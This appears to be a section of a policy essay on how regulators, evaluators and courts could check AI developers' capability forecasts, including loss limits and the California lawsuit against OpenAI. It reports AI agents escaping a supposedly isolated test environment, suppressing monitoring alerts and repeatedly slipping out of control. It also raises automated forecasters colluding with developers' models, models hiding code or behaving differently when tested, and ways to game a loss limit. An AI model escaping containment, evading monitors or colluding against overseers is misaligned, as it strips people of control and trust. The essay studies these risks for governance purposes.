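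## Who checks a developer's forecast

A joint forecast would still combine companies' estimates of their own models. A developer knows the most about its planned model, but it also has the most to lose from a high forecast, which could require it to buy better security, delay a release or cancel a training run.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) points out that companies don't bear the full cost of the harm they risk. Suppose a delay to prepare safeguards would cost $500 million, and a dangerous model released without them would do $50 billion of damage. For society, the delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 percent. If the company would pay for only 5 percent of the damage, the delay makes financial sense for the company only if that chance is above 20 percent. A developer whose honest estimate is 10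 percent therefore has a reason to release the model without the safeguards and to report a lower estimate.

A developer could produce a low forecast without lying. Several methods of carrying over an older model's post-training gains are defensible, and in the earlier hacking example they gave forecasts of 30, 41 and 50 percent. The developer can pick the method with the lowest forecast, perhaps without noticing that it prefers that method because of the result. A startup raising money may instead want to predict impressive abilities, but that incentive weakens once a high forecast triggers a delay.

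### Assumptions that outsiders can review

The least intrusive remedy is to make the developer write down what its forecast depends on. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to independent experts. Seven of these assumptions concern future models.

| What the forecaster assumes | Could a developer justify it, in their view? |
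|---|---|
| The forecaster has considered every way the next models could cause harm | Perhaps eventually for misuse by people, but not for models acting alone |
| The tests really measure the precursor capability | Perhaps for misuse |
| The dangerous ability can't appear without the precursor | Not rigorously |
| Elicitation brings out the precursor fully | Perhaps for misuse |
| Enough compute separates the precursor from the dangerous ability | No |
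| The forecaster is tracking everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if developers have to report honestly |
| The predictions are accurate enough | Not without a track record |

Reviewers need to understand the developer's methods and have no stake in the result. They may also have to work partly in private, because a published list of threats could give attackers ideas.

The main objection comes from the right-hand column. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulators could stop the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with very high probability, but they think nobody can currently justify several of them. Applying this rule strictly would mean halting frontier development at once. A milder rule would keep the list but require a larger safety margin for each weak assumption. For example, a developer that couldn't show that a precursor ability appears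 before the dangerous one would have to prepare as if both will arrive together.

### Early warnings for governments

Governments could also make their own forecasts if developers gave them test results early enough. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) summarises two papers that propose dividing the path to each dangerous capability into zones, from basic skills to those just short of an unacceptable risk. Each zone would contain skills that a model needs in order to cause the harm. A developer would notify a government body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the EU's AI Office, as soon as it found that a model had one of these skills. The closer the skill was to the dangerous capability, the more tightly the government body would guard the information. It would also alert its counterparts abroad if they could keep the information secure.

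For hacking, the zones might start with exploiting known software flaws, continue with finding unknown ones, and end just short of taking over hardened networks. A government body that knew when several companies' models had entered each zone could estimate how soon models would enter the next one, without relying on any company's forecast.

The companies would have to use the same zones. Apollo Research suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, should lead work on an initial agreement, although this would let the companies draft the definitions that determine when they have to report. The biggest weakness is that precursors may not give useful warning, as Apollo found when it checked its own tests for scheming. The duty to report also begins only when a developer identifies a skill, so a company that tests less has less to report. Regulators could fix that by setting a minimum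 testing schedule.

### Access for outside evaluators

An evaluator who can only prompt the finished model, as customers do, cannot check a forecast made six months earlier. Checking it requires the training plan, the results of the small runs and the checkpoints. To find out whether weak elicitation made the forecast too low, the evaluator also needs a version of the model without safeguards and permission to train it further. In May 2026, Apollo Research argued that evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine the inside of a model, because its awareness that it is being tested can undermine the results.

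Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research is done by AI. Evaluators with this access could also record the company's forecasts before each training run and score them afterwards.

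Companies' main objection is that deep access exposes their trade secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this concern can limit what the public learns. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published report. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern because the evidence behind a good forecast also shows how to build the model. But METR thought much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it.

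Some of the secrecy may be less necessary than companies think. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information but strongly suspected that METR's full report contained the losses of Anthropic's models. Anthropic published those losses a month after METR's report, and less than two weeks after OpenAI published its own. If Calvin is right, Anthropic quickly changed its view of what it could safely reveal once a rival had published first. In the meantime, evaluators could give regulators the full report and the public a shorter one.

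### Permission to continue

Reviewers and evaluators may conclude that a forecast is too low, but the developer still decides how to respond. Under an approval system, a regulator would decide, as drug regulators do before a company can test a medicine on people and again before it can sell it. The developer would submit its forecast before pretraining, and the regulator would approve training up to a planned checkpoint. The regulator would then compare the model's results at that checkpoint with the forecast before approving the next stage.

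A regulator could give developers less reason to forecast low by acting on their past errors. If a developer predicted a score of 30 on a hacking test at the first checkpoint and the model scored 42, the regulator could add 12 points to the developer's later predictions, schedule the next checkpoint sooner, or do both.

The drawback is that approval takes time and expertise. A 100-day training run that stopped for three 30-day reviews would take 190 days. If training continued during the reviews, the model could become dangerous before the regulator had finished reviewing an earlier version. Few regulators have the staff for this, as the AI Office's evaluation unit of 36 people suggests. Officials are also biased toward delay, because the public will blame them for a disaster they approved but will rarely notice a useful model they held back.

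### Automated forecasters inside the companies

Abaluck proposes that AI models outside the developer's control make the forecasts. A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems and give them read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would separately estimate the probability of particular disasters within one, three, six and twelve months if the company continued with its plans. A high enough probability would trigger government action, most naturally a pause in frontier development and an audit by people. The company could resume work once the estimated probability of disaster if it did so had fallen for a fixed period.

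The forecasts would have to be as precise as contracts on a prediction market. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a hypothetical GPT-7 to outside programmers before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The forecasters estimate the chance that an incident that the model substantially contributed to will have killed at least a million people by June 2029.

The plan depends on AI models being good forecasters. Abaluck found that on ForecastBench, which scores predictions about real events, the best models of 2025 and 2026 were about as accurate as the public's median forecast but less accurate than proven superforecasters. The comparison is indirect because the human forecasts date from July 2024, so Abaluck had to link the two periods through models that took part in both. Access to inside information might give the models an advantage, but that still needs testing. Abaluck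 wants the models to demonstrate their accuracy first on frequent events, such as release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and minor security incidents, and wants superforecasters to supplement the models until the models are equally accurate.

Even an excellent record on those events would be limited evidence of how well a forecaster predicts disasters, which are too rare to provide a test. The chance of seeing no disaster in ten years is about 90 percent if the true risk is 1 percent a year, and still about 60 percent if it is 5 percent. A regulator could therefore wait a decade without learning which estimate was right, although the choice between them might decide whether a company has to stop work.

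Abaluck also considers how the plan could be abused. A forecaster built on Claude that read OpenAI's code might leak it to Anthropic, so the systems would run on isolated computers and release only probabilities, plus sealed explanations for the regulator. A developer's models might collude with the forecasters, so the agency would use several forecasters of different origins and hide their identities from the companies. Companies that deliberately hid information would face heavy fines, loss of permission to train models, and criminal charges. Abaluck concedes that it may be impossible to stop advanced models from hiding code.

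Isolation is a weak point, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment in 2026. A system with access to every frontier developer's code would also be a very attractive target for spies, because one break-in could expose all the companies.

Setting the trigger is difficult too. Abaluck thinks immediate action is necessary if the risk of human extinction within a year exceeds 10 percent, but leaves other thresholds for later work. One suggestion is to use the highest individual risk as the headline figure, but this would understate the total risk. Two independent risks of 6 percent would give a figure of 6 percent, although the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 12 percent. Random errors would instead cause false alarms. If the agency tracked ten risks and each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one that month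 would be about 40 percent.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In the November 2026 article where he published OpenAI's losses, Pachocki also made a proposal that doesn't require anyone to forecast a particular danger. Developers would agree on a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. They would then set the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

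A limit on loss has a practical advantage over a limit on hacking ability, because developers can predict fairly well before a training run whether they will cross the loss limit, and can stop in time if they get close.

Pachocki does not specify who would measure the loss. Davidmanheim reports that several OpenAI employees explained soon after the article appeared that they weren't making a specific proposal. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* for the AI Futures Project, think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared test text for all frontier companies. They support even a simple version, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least a few months, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. But they consider it worse than some other ways of slowing AI development.

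Larsen and colleagues worry, among other things, that developers could game a limit on loss. They imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that text zero probability. An auditor would notice that quickly, but a developer could more subtly make a model always reserve 5 percent of its probability for tokens that never occur. This would raise its loss by −ln(0.95), or about 0.05, without changing the order in which it ranks the real tokens. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then measure 0.74 and appear to meet a minimum of 0.70.

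Auditors would therefore need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even then, Larsen and colleagues expect disputes about what counts as cheating. For example, a company might have a good reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, even if this raised its ordinary loss.

Progress could also continue below the limit. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into AI researchers better than any human. If Ivanov's results for open-weight models also hold for closed ones, a cap on loss would slow progress by about half at most. Companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that they couldn't fully use. Anyone who stole these methods, or a company that left the agreement, could then apply them all at once. Larsen and colleagues would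 strongly prefer an agreement that also restricted this build-up.

The condition for lifting the limit is even less clear than the limit. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and doubts that anyone will soon. A new kind of monitor would be a usable milestone only if the companies agreed on a test and a pass mark for it, such as the share of deliberately planted misbehaviour it must catch.

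Kaplan welcomed the proposal and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises. Loss doesn't measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds, so a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Companies could easily make their loss look worse. A limit on pretraining would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and graders a model trains on), and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

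Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to 凤凰网, he thinks these measures could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under the proposal, a company would wait for a period after finishing a new model before using internal models capable of advancing the frontier to develop more powerful AI.

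These measures are closer to the actual dangers, but developers can't take them until the model exists, and can predict them much less accurately than they can predict loss. Even then, the effect of AI on research is hard to measure, as METR found at Anthropic. The two approaches would work better together. A company could use a loss limit to decide when to stop pretraining, and Amodei's waiting period would give testers time to check the finished model before it helped build its successor.

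### Foreseeability and the California lawsuit

Courts can act without any of these schemes, though usually only after something has gone wrong. Under American negligence law, a company generally must take reasonable care to prevent harm that a reasonable company in its position would have foreseen. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact events. A developer that tests a hacking model on poorly isolated computers could therefore be liable for a break-in even if nobody could have predicted the victim or the method.

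A well-known formula comes from the judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is careless if it skips a precaution and

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. If better isolation would cost $10 million and prevent a 1 percent chance of $2 billion in damage, the company should pay for it, because B is less than P × L, which is $20 million. Courts rarely do the calculation with real numbers. A capability forecast helps estimate P, which also depends on whether the model would use the ability and whether the safeguards would hold.

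On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that OpenAI ignored signs that its agents had already escaped, and that the company had been warning about AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years.

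California describes the models as unpredictable, which is compatible with the claim that the attack was foreseeable. A company that knows a capable hacking model behaves unpredictably has even more reason to isolate it well.

California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, so the court may never have to decide whether OpenAI was negligent. Smalley reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, which is trivial for OpenAI unless the court counts a very large number of them. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At one violation each, 80 incidents would cost $200,000. The other remedies could matter far more. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices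 and give up any profits from practices the court finds unlawful.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and its new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. Those steps show how OpenAI responded, but they are little evidence of what it should have foreseen. The comparison with other labs could help OpenAI argue that its practices were normal, but a danger that every lab recognises is also easier to foresee. The court will have to consider how much the labs knew about the danger before July.

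### Better forecasts or fewer written ones

Liability makes companies pay for more of the harm they cause. If the company in the $50 billion example had to cover half of the damage instead of 5 percent, a delay would make financial sense once the chance of danger reached 2 percent, rather than 20 percent. The company would then want an accurate forecast for its own protection.

A written forecast can also become evidence against the company. Suppose a memo puts the chance that a planned model could escape its test environment at 20 percent, and the company goes ahead without strengthening the environment. If the model escapes, the memo would be strong evidence in a lawsuit that the company knew of the risk. California is already using OpenAI's publications in this way. According to Boone, Bonta cites the company's disclosure that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts, and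 its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

A cautious lawyer might advise researchers to discuss probabilities aloud and write "cannot rule out" in the report. Avoiding forecasts wouldn't be a complete defence, because courts also ask what a reasonable company should have known. But proving what a company should have known is harder than producing a memo that shows what it did know.

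Liability by itself will probably make AI developers think more carefully in private and write vaguer documents. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is stronger. A legal duty to file a dated probability before each large training run would remove the option of writing nothing, and regulators could penalise a missing forecast even if no harm followed.

Lawmakers could also protect companies that forecast honestly and act on the result. American transport law offers a partial precedent by barring people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule could keep a forecast out of court if the company had taken the precautions the forecast called for. A developer that predicted a 20 percent chance of escape and strengthened its test environment would then be safer in court than one that had made no prediction.
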